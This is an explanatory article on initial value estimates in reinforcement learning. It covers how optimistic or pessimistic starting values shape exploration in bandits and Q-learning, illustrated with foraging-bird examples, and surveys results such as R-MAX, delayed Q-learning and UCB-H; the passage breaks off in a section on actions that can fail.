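# Optimistic and Pessimistic Initial Values for States a Learner Has Not Visited

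## What is an initial value, and why does every learner need one?

An initial value is a learner's estimate of how good a state or action is before the learner has any experience of it. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn what to do from rewards, by trial and error. Many reinforcement learning methods keep a running estimate of how good each option is and choose by comparing the estimates, so an untried option needs an estimate too. The higher its initial value, the more likely the learner is to try it. Psychologists and biologists use the same arithmetic to model people in gambling tasks and animals looking for food, so they also have to choose initial values.

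A bird can reach two feeders. It has used the old one for weeks and gets about four seeds a visit. The new one appeared this morning and would yield six, but the bird has no way of knowing that. The bird's state is its present situation, here a perch from which it can see both feeders. Its actions are to fly to one or the other. The reward is a number for what it gets immediately, here the seeds it eats. Value is the total future reward the bird can expect from a state, or from taking an action in a state. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, stress that reward and value can differ. For example, a bare hedge offers nothing to eat, but it has a high value if it regularly leads to a good feeder. When one choice doesn't affect the next, as with the two feeders, comparing the average reward per visit is enough.

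The simplest way to use such estimates is greedy choice, always taking the action with the highest current estimate. A common variant, epsilon-greedy choice, does the same except that, with a small probability ε (epsilon), it picks at random from all the actions. Sutton and Barto compared the two on 2,000 randomly generated problems with ten actions each, starting every estimate at zero. Over 1,000 choices per problem, the purely greedy learner found the best action in only about a third of the problems. It earned a reward of about 1 per choice, where 1.55 was possible. With ε at 0.1, the learner usually found the best action but chose it at most 91% of the time, because one choice in ten was still random and only a tenth of those landed on the best action.

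A learner needs an initial value because it can't calculate an estimate for an option it has never tried. The obvious method is to average the rewards an option has given so far, but for the new feeder that means dividing zero seeds by zero visits. Sutton and Barto use a default value, such as 0, instead. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that one of the best-known algorithms in the field arrives at the true values under certain conditions, and they take the initial values as given. An initial value can also express a guess, as in Sutton and Barto's tic-tac-toe player, which starts every undecided position at 0.5, an even chance of winning.

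An initial value of 0 is an estimate, though it can look like having no opinion. A greedy bird that starts the new feeder at 0 makes the same choices as it would if it had visited that feeder a hundred times and always found it empty.

Any learner that estimates values needs initial values, even if they are implicit. For example, one rule in Sutton and Barto's book adds an allowance for uncertainty to each estimate and treats any action with no visits as the best one available, which amounts to an infinitely high initial value. Only learners that do not estimate values are exempt. The same book describes one that keeps only relative preferences among actions. Adding 1,000 to every preference does not change what that learner does, whereas adding 1,000 to every initial value would change a value learner's behaviour from the first reward onwards.

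### How fast an initial value fades

Once the bird does visit the new feeder, it can revise its estimate by a simple rule:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

Each update closes a fraction of the gap between the estimate and the new outcome, and this fraction is called the learning rate. Suppose the bird's initial estimate for the new feeder is 2 seeds, the feeder gives 6 each time, and the learning rate is 0.1. The first visit moves the estimate from 2 to 2.4, and the second moves it to 2.76.

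With a learning rate of α, the rule turns an initial value Q and a first outcome R into (1 − α)Q + αR. Each visit multiplies the initial value's share of the estimate by 1 − α, so after n visits that share is (1 − α)^n. The outcomes make up the rest, and the latest one has the most weight. When α is 0.1, the initial value's share is 35% after 10 visits and about 10% after 22.

Higher learning rates shorten this greatly. Leimar, Dall and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of behavioral flexibility and the forming and breaking of habits*, simulated foragers that choose among eight feeding options by this update rule, with ε at 0.01, and in which both the initial value and the learning rate evolve by natural selection. In their main case, the initial value evolved to 9.36, although the typical option gave a reward of about 1, and the learning rate evolved to 0.90. For an option with a reward of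 exactly 1, the estimate then falls from 9.36 to 1.84 after one visit and 1.08 after two. The drawback of such a high rate is that the estimate depends mostly on the last outcome. When rewards from the same option varied more from visit to visit, the learning rate evolved to 0.66, compared with 0.95 when they varied little.

Sample averaging sets the estimate to the mean of all outcomes so far. It follows the same update rule, with a learning rate of 1/n on the nth visit. The rate is 1 on the first visit, so the first outcome completely replaces the initial value.

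McNamara, Houston and Leimar (2021), in *Learning, exploitation and bias in games*, gave their simulated animals a rule that lies between the two. Each animal estimates an action's value by adding a constant to the total reward it has received from that action, then dividing by one more than the number of times it has tried it. The constant acts as a single imaginary observation made before the first try, and its weight in the estimate after n tries is 1/(1 + n). They made the constant positive to encourage early sampling.

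| Share of the initial value left after | 1 visit | 2 visits | 10 visits | 22 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant learning rate of 0.1 | 90% | 81% | 35% | 10% |
| Constant learning rate of 0.9 | 10% | 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Initial value as one extra observation | 50% | 33% | 9% | 4% |
| Sample average | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

People who build learners accept the slow fade in the first row because the world changes, and a constant learning rate favours recent outcomes. A plain average gives a visit from last winter as much weight as one from this morning. Sutton and Barto also describe a learning rate that starts at 1 on the first visit and then falls towards the chosen constant, so that the first visit erases the initial value and later updates still favour recent outcomes.

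A learning rate can also shrink too fast. One standard condition for an estimate to reach the true value is that the sum of the learning rates over all visits grows without limit, so that the updates can overcome any initial value. Rates of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on don't meet this condition because their sum is finite. With those rates, at least half of the initial value remains in the estimate however many visits the learner makes.

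All these figures count visits, because the initial value's influence does not fade with time alone. Watkins and Dayan's proof illustrates this with a stack of cards, which records the learner's experiences in order and has the initial values on the bottom card. To find the estimate for an action in some state, you search down from the top for a card that matches both, then toss a coin that comes up heads with a probability equal to the learning rate. If it comes up heads, you use the experience on that card; otherwise, you discard it and keep searching. The chance of reaching the bottom is the share of the initial value that remains in the estimate. If the learner has never tried the action in that state, no card matches and every search ends at the bottom. This is why the main condition in their theorem is that the learner must try every action in every state infinitely often. They note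 that no method could guarantee finding the best behaviour under a weaker condition.

The initial value can change what a study of human learning appears to show, though many researchers have treated it as a formality because they expected its effect to disappear after enough trials. Ni, Sun and Li (2023), in *The shadowing effect of initial expectation on learning asymmetry*, tested that assumption by fitting the update rule to people's choices between pairs of options that paid off with some probability. In two experiments, with 27 and 29 people in the analysis, the model that fitted best gave each person their own initial value and separate learning rates for good and bad surprises. In the experiment where a win counted as 1 and the odds were fixed, the average initial value was 0.17, lower than the value of even the worst option, which paid a quarter of the time. People in that experiment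 appeared to learn equally fast from good and bad surprises when the initial value was fixed at 0.5, but faster from bad ones when it was free to vary.

This evidence is indirect, since nobody asked the participants what they expected, and Ni and colleagues acknowledge that a low fitted value might reflect a lack of vigour in responding. Letting the initial value vary also does not always improve the fit. In *Punishments Enhance Reward Learning by Modulating Striatal Prediction Errors*, it did no better, on a measure that penalises extra parameters, than fixing the value at 0.5 for pairs of options that could win and −0.5 for pairs that could lose. Those fixed values fit better than zero when people faced both kinds of pair together, though the study's main result held under all three schemes. It therefore remains unclear how much initial values differ from person to person, but setting them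 all to zero without checking is risky.

### Estimates built on other estimates

Rewards often come several steps after the actions that led to them, so many learners update the estimate for one state from the current estimate for the next state, without waiting for the final outcome. This is called bootstrapping, which Sutton and Barto describe as learning "a guess from a guess".

Suppose a bird is learning the values of a hedge and the feeder it leads to, with a learning rate of 0.5 and initial values of 2 for the hedge and 10 for the feeder. The bird lands on the hedge, finds nothing there and moves on to the feeder. The outcome for the hedge is the reward of 0 plus the feeder's current estimate of 10, so the hedge's estimate rises from 2 to 2 + 0.5 × (10 − 2) = 6. The bird has not eaten anything yet, and the whole rise comes from the feeder's initial value. If the feeder had started at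 2, the hedge's estimate would have stayed at 2.

An initial value can affect estimates even for states the learner has visited many times. Q-learning, which Watkins and Dayan analysed, updates an action's estimate using the highest estimate among the actions available in the next state. One untried action with a high initial value is therefore enough to raise the estimate for any action that leads to that state.

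### Optimistic and pessimistic initial values

An initial value is optimistic if it is above the true value of the state or action, and pessimistic if it is below. The learner has no access to the true value, so it cannot determine whether its initial value is optimistic or pessimistic.

How far an initial value is from the true value matters, as well as whether it is too high or too low. *Provably Efficient and Agile Randomized Q-Learning* (2025) presents an algorithm for tasks with a fixed number of steps. Its fast learning rates make the weight on the optimistic initial value shrink exponentially, so the algorithm adds a second set of estimates that gives that value more emphasis. It also sets the initial value above the highest total reward possible in the task, because its mathematical guarantee relies on this. *ReversedQ* (2026) cuts the initial value in half, to the number of steps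 left in the task, and reports a large effect from that change alone.

Pessimism in this sense does not always make a learner avoid an unfamiliar option. The new feeder is worth 6 seeds a visit and the old one 4. An initial value of 8 for the new feeder is optimistic, and a greedy bird goes there. An initial value of 5 is pessimistic, but the bird still goes there because 5 is more than 4. With an initial value of 2, it stays with the old feeder. A greedy learner avoids a new option only if the initial value is lower than the learner's estimate for an option it already has.

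With a learning rate of 0.1, a bird that starts at 2 would need seven visits to the new feeder before its estimate passed 4. A greedy bird would never make those visits. An epsilon-greedy bird with ε at 0.1 chooses at random one time in ten, and half of those random choices take it to the new feeder, so it would need about 140 choices to make seven visits. At the forager model's ε of 0.01, it would need about 1,400.

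A learner corrects its estimate only by visiting, and the estimate determines whether it visits. If the initial value is too high, the bird goes to the new feeder and the visit lowers the estimate, but if it is too low, the bird may stay away and the estimate won't change. A false belief that lasts for this reason is called a learning trap. Experiments on animals are needed to determine whether neophobia, an animal's avoidance of something because it is new, comes from a low initial value of this kind.

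## How does an optimistic initial value make a greedy learner explore?

A greedy learner explores only if an untried action looks better than the actions it already knows. An optimistic initial value makes untried actions look better. The learner tries one, gets less than the estimate, lowers the estimate and turns to another action whose estimate is still high. It therefore tries the alternatives without ever choosing at random.

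Sutton and Barto tested this on the same set of 2,000 problems in which plain greedy choice found the best of ten actions only a third of the time. Researchers call such problems bandits, after the slot machine, and call the actions arms. The true values of the arms came from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each reward was the arm's true value plus random noise, also with a standard deviation of 1. One learner started every estimate at +5 and chose greedily. The other started at 0 and chose at random one time in ten. Both had a learning rate of 0.1. The best arm was worth about 1.55 on average, so +5 was far too high for nearly every arm.

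The optimistic learner did worse than the epsilon-greedy learner at first because it spent many choices on poor arms. It did better later because its exploration died away as its estimates fell, while the epsilon-greedy learner kept making some random choices to the end.

The optimistic learner's curve also has an early spike, where the share of problems in which it picks the best arm jumps and then drops straight back. Sutton and Barto leave the explanation as an exercise. The first pull of an arm moves its estimate from 5 to 4.5 plus a tenth of the reward. Rewards above 5 are very rare, so the untried arms, still at 5, almost always have higher estimates, and the learner pulls each arm once in its first ten choices. During that round it picks the best arm one time in ten, by chance. On the eleventh choice, it picks the arm that gave the highest first reward, because every estimate is now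 4.5 plus a tenth of a single reward. That arm is the best one much more often than one time in ten, which produces the spike. The second pull lowers the arm's estimate by roughly another 0.4, usually below those of the arms pulled only once. The learner therefore moves to the arm with the second-highest first reward on the twelfth choice, and the curve falls.

After that, the learner no longer goes through the arms in distinct rounds, because the estimates of good arms fall more slowly than those of bad ones. Without noise, one pull of a worst arm worth −1.55 lowers its estimate about as much as two pulls lower the estimate of a best arm worth 1.55. After two pulls, the worst arm's estimate is 3.76, and the best arm's estimate takes five pulls to drop below that. The learner therefore chooses the best arm increasingly often while both estimates are still far too high.

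### How long the optimism lasts

Without noise, the estimate for an arm worth 0 starts at 5 and is 5 × 0.9^n after n visits, which gives 1.57 after 11 visits and 1.41 after 12. The best arm's estimate also starts at 5 and falls towards 1.55, but never below it. The learner therefore keeps returning to the worthless arm until that arm's estimate is under 1.55, which takes 12 visits.

In general, the learner permanently stops choosing an arm with true value v and initial value Q once v + (Q − v)(1 − α)^n is less than the value of the best arm, where α is the learning rate and n is the number of times the learner has chosen the arm. The table applies this to a best arm worth 1.55 and a learning rate of 0.1.

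| Initial value | Visits before an arm worth 0 drops out | Visits before an arm worth 1 drops out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 12 | 19 |
| 10 | 18 | 27 |
| 50 | 33 | 43 |

Arms that are nearly as good as the best one get the most visits, which is sensible because they are the hardest to tell apart from it. Raising the initial value from 5 to 50 adds only 21 visits to an arm worth 0, because each visit removes a tenth of the remaining excess. With an initial value of 5 and ten arms spread out as ten random draws typically are, about 110 of the 1,000 choices in each of Sutton and Barto's runs go to the nine worse arms.

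The learning rate matters just as much. At a rate of 0.9, a single visit lowers the estimate for the worthless arm from 5 to 0.5, and the learner stops choosing it. If the learner instead keeps a plain average of its rewards, the first reward from an arm replaces the initial value, so optimism makes the learner try each arm exactly once. After that, it is an ordinary greedy learner and can abandon the best arm after one unlucky reward.

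### How optimism spreads back from an untried action

A bandit learner can try any arm at any time, but in most tasks the untried action is several steps away, and the learner has to reach it through states it already knows. Bootstrapping lets a greedy learner do this because the estimate for an action includes the highest estimate in the state it leads to, so an untried action's optimistic value raises the estimates of the actions that lead to it.

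Tasks without a fixed end usually also have a discount factor, written γ (gamma), a number below 1 that multiplies the value of the next state at every step, so distant rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a bird on its perch values a trip to the old feeder at 4. It can also fly to a hedge, where it has never found food. Beyond the hedge is a gap in a wall, and flying through it, which the bird has never done, has an initial value of 10. Once the bird has updated its estimates until they are consistent with each other, its estimate for flying to the hedge is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. This is more than 4, so the bird flies to the hedge, although it knows there is no food there, and then through the gap.

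If there is no food beyond the wall either, the estimate for the gap falls as the bird tries the new actions on the other side. The estimate for the hedge then falls on later visits, and the bird returns to the old feeder. With these numbers, the bird would cross up to eight known, empty places to reach one untried action, because 10 × 0.9^8 is 4.3. At nine places the estimate is 3.9, so the bird stays with the old feeder.

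Random choices are a poor substitute for this kind of travel. Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, illustrate the problem with a "combination lock", a design they trace back at least to Sven Koenig and Reid Simmons. Each attempt lasts a fixed number of steps. Throughout the first half, only one action at each step keeps the learner on the right path, and any other action throws it off for the rest of the attempt. Only a learner that stays on the path earns anything. If Q-learning starts with every estimate at 0, no estimate changes until the learner completes the path by luck. With 4 actions and 20 steps, the chance of that is at most about one in a million per attempt. With an optimistic start, each failed attempt lowers the estimates along the route the learner took, so untried routes look better.

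The drawback is that optimistic estimates can be slow to correct. An estimate can't settle until the estimates it depends on have settled, so a single untried action can keep the estimates too high for a long chain of states leading up to it.

### How high the initial value must be, and how long learning takes

Researchers used optimism for years without a proof that it worked. Sutton and Barto call it a simple trick and do not consider it a generally useful way to encourage exploration. Later proofs separately address the size of the initial value and the time learning takes.

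Even-Dar and Mansour give the most direct answer on how large the initial values should be in *Convergence of Optimistic and Incremental Q-Learning*, which analyses Q-learning with high initial values and purely greedy choice. Rewards in their setting lie between 0 and some maximum, so the highest possible value, Vmax, is the maximum reward divided by 1 − γ. With rewards of at most 1 and γ at 0.9, Vmax is 10. They set each initial estimate to Vmax divided by the share of the initial value that will be left after T updates. If estimates started at Vmax itself, a few unlucky outcomes could push a good action's estimate down before the learner had tried it properly. With the larger starting value, the remaining part of the initial value is worth at least Vmax for the first T visits, and because rewards are never negative, the outcomes can't pull the estimate below that. An action with fewer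 than T visits therefore always looks at least as good as any action could truly be, and T is large enough for the noise to average out.

The resulting initial values can be very large. Under the previous section's rule, which counts the initial value as one extra observation, the initial value's share of the estimate is 1/101 after 100 visits. Guaranteeing 100 visits therefore requires an initial value of 101 × Vmax, or 1,010 in the example. If the learning rate is ever exactly 1, the share falls to zero and no initial value is high enough.

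Under these conditions, the learner eventually behaves near-optimally with high probability. Its behaviour may be slightly worse than optimal because T visits can leave a small error in an estimate. If that error is smaller than the gap in value between the best action and the next best, the learner converges to optimal behaviour. The proof also assumes that the learner can reach every state from every other state, and it gives no bound on how long this takes.

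Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) did set a limit in *R-max*, though for a different kind of learner. R-MAX keeps a model of which states follow each action and what reward it brings. In the initial model, every action in every state gives the maximum reward and leads to a fictitious state where the maximum reward continues forever. The learner works out the best plan for this model and follows it. Once it has tried a state-action pair often enough, it marks the pair as known, replaces the fictitious outcome with the frequencies it has observed, and plans again. The optimism about a pair stays at full strength until the pair becomes known and then disappears at once, whereas in the bandit it fades a little with each visit.

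The key step in the proof is that, when the learner carries out such a plan in the real task, the plan either earns close to the best possible reward or has a reasonable chance of reaching a pair that is still unknown. The second case can't continue forever, because there are a limited number of pairs and each becomes known after a limited number of visits. The learner never has to decide whether to explore. Brafman and Tennenholtz wanted this property because their method also covers games against an opponent, who might be able to block any deliberate attempt to explore.

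They proved that, with high probability, R-MAX earns near-optimal average reward within a number of steps polynomial in the size of the task, the accuracy required and the time a good policy needs to reach its long-run average. The number of steps thus grows as a fixed power of these quantities, not exponentially as it does in the combination lock. The learner has to recognise which state it is in and know the maximum reward in advance, though Brafman and Tennenholtz believed the second assumption could be removed. The result is mainly of interest where every state stays reachable, because elsewhere a learner's first mistake may be irreversible.

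Learning in polynomial time can still be very slow. Their formula for the number of visits that make a pair known includes the cube of 4 × states × planning steps × maximum reward ÷ permitted error. For a toy task with ten states, ten planning steps, a maximum reward of 1 and a permitted error of 0.1, that comes to 64 billion visits per pair. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, point out that bounds of this kind cover the worst case and can be too conservative for practical tasks. The theorem is valuable because it shows that optimism is sound, but its visit count is not a recommended setting.

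A model takes a lot of memory, because it needs an entry for every state that might follow every pair. Strehl, Li, Wiewiora and colleagues (2006), in *PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, proved a similar guarantee for a learner that stores little more than one estimate per pair. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Their method, delayed Q-learning, starts each estimate at the highest possible value and always chooses greedily. Once it has collected a fixed number of outcomes for a pair, it averages them, adds a small constant, and adopts the result only if it is clearly lower than the old estimate, so estimates can only go down. If they start at 10 and every accepted change is at least 0.1, no pair can have more than 100 changes. The proof uses this limit to bound the total number of steps on which the learner behaves badly.

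### Why noisy outcomes require bonuses

Noise can push a good action's estimate so low that a greedy learner stops taking it, just as a low initial value can. A high initial value protects against this only while it still raises the estimate enough for the learner to keep taking the action.

Suppose the new feeder holds 12 seeds half the time and nothing the other half, averaging 6, while the old feeder reliably gives 4. If a bird that averages its outcomes finds the new feeder empty on its first visit, which happens half the time, its estimate drops to 0 whatever the initial value was, and it never returns. With a learning rate of 0.1, the bird tolerates more empty visits but still ends up abandoning the new feeder. Its estimate keeps fluctuating with recent outcomes, and eleven empty visits in a row are enough to take it below 4 even from the highest level it could reach. Such a run is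 bound to happen eventually if the bird keeps visiting.

R-MAX and delayed Q-learning deal with noise by waiting until they have many outcomes before they change anything. A learner can instead update immediately and add a count-based bonus, which shrinks as the number of visits grows. The error in an average of n noisy outcomes typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so a bonus that shrinks at the same rate can keep the average plus the bonus above the true value. If the bird adds 12/√n seeds to its average for the new feeder, the total is 12 after one empty visit and 6 after four. The total would fall below 4 only after ten empty visits in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024, or after a longer run that was almost as bad.

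Jin and colleagues built this into Q-learning. Their algorithm, UCB-H, is for tasks that restart after a fixed number of steps, H, called the horizon. UCB stands for "upper confidence bound", a figure the true value is unlikely to exceed. The reward at each step is at most 1, so no value can exceed H, and every estimate starts at H. The learner chooses greedily. On the nth visit to a state-action pair at a given step, it adds to the outcome a bonus proportional to √(H³/n), multiplied by a logarithmic term that allows for the many pairs and steps where chance could produce misleading outcomes.

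The learning rate on the nth visit is (H + 1)/(H + n), which equals 1 on the first visit, so the first update erases the initial value. Neustroev and de Weerdt (2020) observe in *Generalized Optimistic Q-Learning with Provable Efficiency* that the initial value then affects only the learner's estimates for pairs it has never tried. The bonus has to supply the optimism for pairs the learner has tried a few times.

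Jin and colleagues proved that, with high probability, these bonuses keep every estimate at or above the true value of the best behaviour from that point on. They worked backwards from the last step, showing that if the estimates for the next step are high enough and the bonus offsets unlucky transitions to that step, the estimate for the present step is high enough too. The same reasoning limits how far estimates can exceed the true values, because the excess at one step is at most an average of past excesses at the next step plus the bonuses.

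The unusual learning rate also matters because a plain average would give full weight to early outcomes, when the next step's estimates were still badly inflated. Jin and colleagues chose a rate that puts most of the weight on roughly the latest 1/H of the visits. Each step back then multiplies the error by at most 1 + 1/H, so all H steps together multiply it by less than 2.72. In earlier results with other learning rates, the number of samples needed grew exponentially with H.

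The guarantee for UCB-H limits its regret, the total reward the learner loses compared with the best possible behaviour. With S states, A actions and T steps in all, the regret grows no faster than √(H⁴SAT), apart from logarithmic factors. Taking a hundred times as many steps therefore multiplies this limit by only ten, and the average loss per step falls to a tenth. No algorithm can do better than √(H²SAT) in the worst case, so the guarantee for UCB-H is a factor of H above the best possible. A version whose bonuses take account of how much the outcomes have varied reduces that factor to √H when T is large.

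*Q-learning with UCB Exploration is Sample Efficient for Infinite-Horizon MDP* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2019) adapts the method to tasks without a fixed end, where it can be compared with the methods that wait. The table gives the proven bounds on the number of steps at which the learner's behaviour is more than a tolerance ε worse than optimal, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Limit on poor steps | Effect of doubling the states | Effect of halving the tolerance |
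|---|---|---|---|
| R-MAX (Strehl and colleagues) | S²A / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶) | 4 times as many | 8 times as many |
| Delayed Q-learning (Strehl and colleagues) | SA / (ε⁴(1 − γ)⁸) | 2 times as many | 16 times as many |
| Q-learning with bonuses (Dong and colleagues) | SA / (ε²(1 − γ)⁷) | 2 times as many | 4 times as many |

All three limits grow at least in proportion to the number of state-action pairs, so an optimistic learner may have to try nearly all of them. Any learner may have to do this if the reward could be anywhere. Strehl and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any learner with such a guarantee needs a number of steps that grows at least as fast as SA/ε².

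Bonuses are unnecessary when outcomes are not random. Neustroev and de Weerdt split the regret of optimistic Q-learning into three parts, which come from the number of state-action pairs to try, the bonuses, and errors caused by random transitions between states. The third part is zero in a deterministic task, so there are no such errors for the bonuses to guard against.

Their experiments offer only weak evidence on how much bonuses help in practice. In a car-replacement task with random breakdowns, UCB-H lost 32% less reward than Q-learning that started from the same high values. But the Q-learning baseline also made random choices, at a declining rate, and UCB-H's bonuses were scaled by a constant of only 0.001, so the random choices may explain more of the difference than the bonuses do. In a deterministic maze, with the bonuses switched off, UCB-H did worse than the baseline, with a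 regret of 5,503 against about 4,900. The firm support for bonuses comes from the mathematical argument and the arithmetic of cases like the half-empty feeder.

### The drive to explore is temporary

An optimistic initial value makes a greedy learner explore only early in learning. Sutton and Barto consider it badly suited to tasks that change, because its effect has worn off by the time the task changes.

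In the bandit example, the worthless arm has an estimate of 1.41 after 12 visits, and the learner settles on the best arm at 1.55. If the rejected arm then improves from 0 to 5, its estimate stays at 1.41 because the learner no longer pulls it. If the favourite arm instead declines to 1.3, the learner's estimate for it soon drops below 1.41, and the learner returns to the rejected arm. The remaining optimism can therefore make a greedy learner explore again when its favourite arm gets worse, but not when a rejected arm improves.

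The methods with guarantees share this weakness. The version of R-MAX that Strehl and colleagues analyse uses only the first batch of outcomes for each pair, so even a later change that the learner encounters every day does not affect its model. Delayed Q-learning never raises an estimate. UCB-H keeps updating, but its bonuses depend on the number of visits and do not grow back while the learner is elsewhere. All the proofs assume that the task's rules stay the same. Even-Dar and Mansour's second algorithm does renew the incentive to explore, by gradually raising the appeal of actions the learner has been passing over.

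### Too much optimism wastes time

In the bandit, a tenfold increase in the initial value added only 21 visits to a worthless arm. It can add many more when there are many states, because each excessive estimate also keeps the estimates for the states before it high.

Strehl and colleagues limit the number of poor steps in terms of the initial values, which can differ from pair to pair but must never be below the true value. For delayed Q-learning, the limit grows with the total excess, which is the sum over all state-action pairs of the initial value minus the best value attainable from that state. If there are 100 pairs and the best attainable value is 5 everywhere, starting at 10 gives a total excess of 500 and starting at 6 gives 100. For R-MAX, the limit depends on how many pairs start above or close to the best attainable value, and that number is 100 in both cases. A well-informed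 guess therefore helps delayed Q-learning more. Both limits also contain the cube of an upper bound on the initial values, so lowering that bound reduces both.

*ReversedQ* tests this directly by halving the initial values. The original algorithm starts its estimates for step h at 2(H − h + 1), which is twice the most a learner can collect from that step onwards if it earns at most 1 per step. The two test tasks are small but difficult to explore. The scores below are scaled so that a random policy gets 0% and a policy with full knowledge of the task gets 100%, and they are shown with 95% confidence intervals.

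| Task | Start at 2(H − h + 1) | Start at H − h + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Combination lock, 5 steps per episode, 20 runs | 9.5% ± 11.0 | 47.4% ± 16.6 |
| Chain of 20 states, 50 steps per episode, 5 runs | 21.8% ± 1.1 | 47.0% ± 3.4 |

The lock has two branches, which end in rewards of 0.25 and 1, and a wrong action sends the learner to a dead end for the rest of the episode. In the chain, the learner starts next to a reward of 0.05 and has to move 19 places, occasionally slipping backwards, to reach a reward of 1. The intervals for the lock are wide but don't overlap, and the result for the chain is clear. The original algorithm also occasionally resets some of its estimates to the initial value, so it has to bring those overestimates down again each time. This probably makes the effect larger than it would be for a learner that sets its initial values only once.

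Nobody has yet proved that the original regret guarantee still holds with the lower initial value. Extra optimism can also protect against extremely bad runs. Khodadadian and Moharrami (2025), in *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning*, analysed count-based bonuses of adjustable size. In their bounds, larger bonuses raise the expected regret but make the probability of an extremely bad run fall faster as the number of episodes grows. Someone who cares mainly about average performance would therefore choose smaller bonuses than someone who has to avoid extremely bad runs.

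Even the reduced values in *ReversedQ* are well above the true ones. At the first of the lock's five steps, the formula gives 5 instead of the earlier 10, but the better branch yields a total reward of only 1 over the whole episode. A tighter upper limit would require knowing more about the task than the number of steps and the maximum reward per step.

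## What makes the same initial value optimistic in one task and pessimistic in another?

Whether an initial value is optimistic depends on the task's rewards. Zero, the usual default, is too low when rewards are positive and too high when they are negative. Suppose the designer of a simulated bird counts seeds, so the old feeder is worth 4 and the new one 6. A greedy bird that starts with a value of 0 for the new feeder never visits it. Another designer scores each visit by how far it falls short of a full meal of 10 seeds, which makes the old feeder worth −6 and the new one −4. Both designers rank the feeders the same way, but the second bird flies to the new feeder at once because its initial value of 0 is higher than −6. The designers may not notice that their scoring made the first bird cautious and the second bold.

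In tasks with a sequence of choices, it helps to convert an initial value into a reward per step. With a discount factor of γ, a reward of r at every step forever is worth r/(1 − γ), so setting an initial value of Q is equivalent to assuming a reward of (1 − γ)Q per step. Setting it to 0 is equivalent to assuming a reward of 0 per step.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) derives the same threshold from the first update. While every estimate still equals the initial value Q, an action with reward r has an outcome of r + γQ. If r is below (1 − γ)Q, the action's estimate falls and a greedy learner switches to another action. If r is above the threshold, the estimate rises and the learner repeats the action. If r equals the threshold, the estimate does not change. With an initial value of 0, this happens whenever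 a step gives no reward, which is most of the time in many tasks.

### Exponential or polynomial time on the same task

In *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Koenig and Simmons (1996) showed that whether an initial value is optimistic or pessimistic for a task can greatly affect how many actions a learner takes to reach a goal for the first time. Their learner has to find the goal in an unfamiliar set of states, where taking the same action in the same state always has the same result.

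Researchers had been using two reward schemes for tasks in which a learner must reach a goal. The goal-reward scheme gives a reward of 1 for the action that reaches the goal and 0 for every other action. The action-penalty scheme gives a reward of −1 for every action. With a discount factor below 1, taking the shortest path to the goal is optimal under both schemes.

Under the goal-reward scheme, a learner that starts every estimate at 0 is in the same position as in the combination lock of the previous section. None of its estimates change until it reaches the goal, so all actions remain tied, and if it breaks ties at random, it wanders at random. Koenig's doctoral thesis, *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* (1997), calculates how long that takes in a row of n states with the start at one end and the goal at the other. The only action in the start state leads one step forward.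 Each state in between has one action that leads a step forward and one that leads back to the start. The learner needs 3 × 2^(n−2) − 2 actions on average to reach the goal, which is 766 for 10 states and 786,430 for 20.

The time can grow exponentially even when mistakes are easier to undo. In another of Koenig's examples, each state between the ends has one action that leads a step forward and two that lead a step back. A single action can undo any mistake, but a random walk drifts away from the goal and takes about 2.1 million actions on average to cross 20 states.

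The action-penalty scheme removes the problem without changing the initial values. After the learner tries its first action, that action's estimate drops from 0 to −1, so the learner prefers actions it has not tried. Koenig and Simmons proved that the number of actions it takes to reach the goal then grows no faster than n³, where n is the number of states, as long as the goal is reachable from every state and the total number of actions available across all states is at most about n². Going from 10 states to 20 multiplies that limit by 8 and the random walk's average by about 1,000.

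The difference is modest in small tasks. In *Exploration with and without a Map*, Koenig and Simmons trace the penalised learner through a row of six states with actions that lead back to the start. It reaches the goal with its 21st action, even though every tie goes to the action that leads back. A random walk takes 46 actions on average. They also prove that no method that starts without knowing what the actions do can improve on n³ in general, where n is the number of states. In one state space, any such method may need at least (n³ − n)/6 actions, or 1,330 for 20 states, because it may try every wrong action first and have to walk back after most of them. Drawing a map does not help there, though it does in some other state spaces.

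The designer can instead keep the goal-reward scheme and raise the initial values from 0 to 1. No action can be worth more than 1, so an initial value of 1 is optimistic, and the same n³ limit applies. If γ is 0.9, the first action's estimate falls from 1 to 0.9 and the learner again turns to untried actions.

The proof in Koenig's thesis matches each estimate under one scheme to an estimate under the other. If the goal is k actions away, the correct value is γ^(k−1) under the goal-reward scheme and −k under the action-penalty scheme without discounting. The matching preserves the order of the estimates, so learners with matching estimates make the same choices. Under the goal-reward scheme, the distance an estimate implies grows without limit as the estimate approaches 0. Under the action-penalty scheme, an estimate of 0 means that the learner is already at the goal. An initial value of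 0 is therefore as pessimistic as possible under the goal-reward scheme, but under the action-penalty scheme it is too optimistic for any state other than the goal.

A record of which actions the learner has tried is not enough by itself. Koenig also analysed a rule that always takes the action used least often in the current state. In the row with actions that lead back to the start, this rule can need exactly as many actions as the random walk needs on average, because it balances the actions within each state but ignores where they lead. Q-learning with optimistic initial values also takes into account how promising the next state looks.

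### When actions can fail

The n³ limits assume that actions never fail and that the learning rate is 1. In *Towards Finite-Sample Convergence of Direct Reinforcement Learning*, Lim and DeJong (2005) compared initial values in tasks where actions sometimes fail. Three Q-learners had a learning rate of 0.05 and chose a random action one time in ten. One started with random optimistic values, one with random pessimistic values and one with zeros, which were also pessimistic because all the rewards were positive. A fourth learner chose every action at random.

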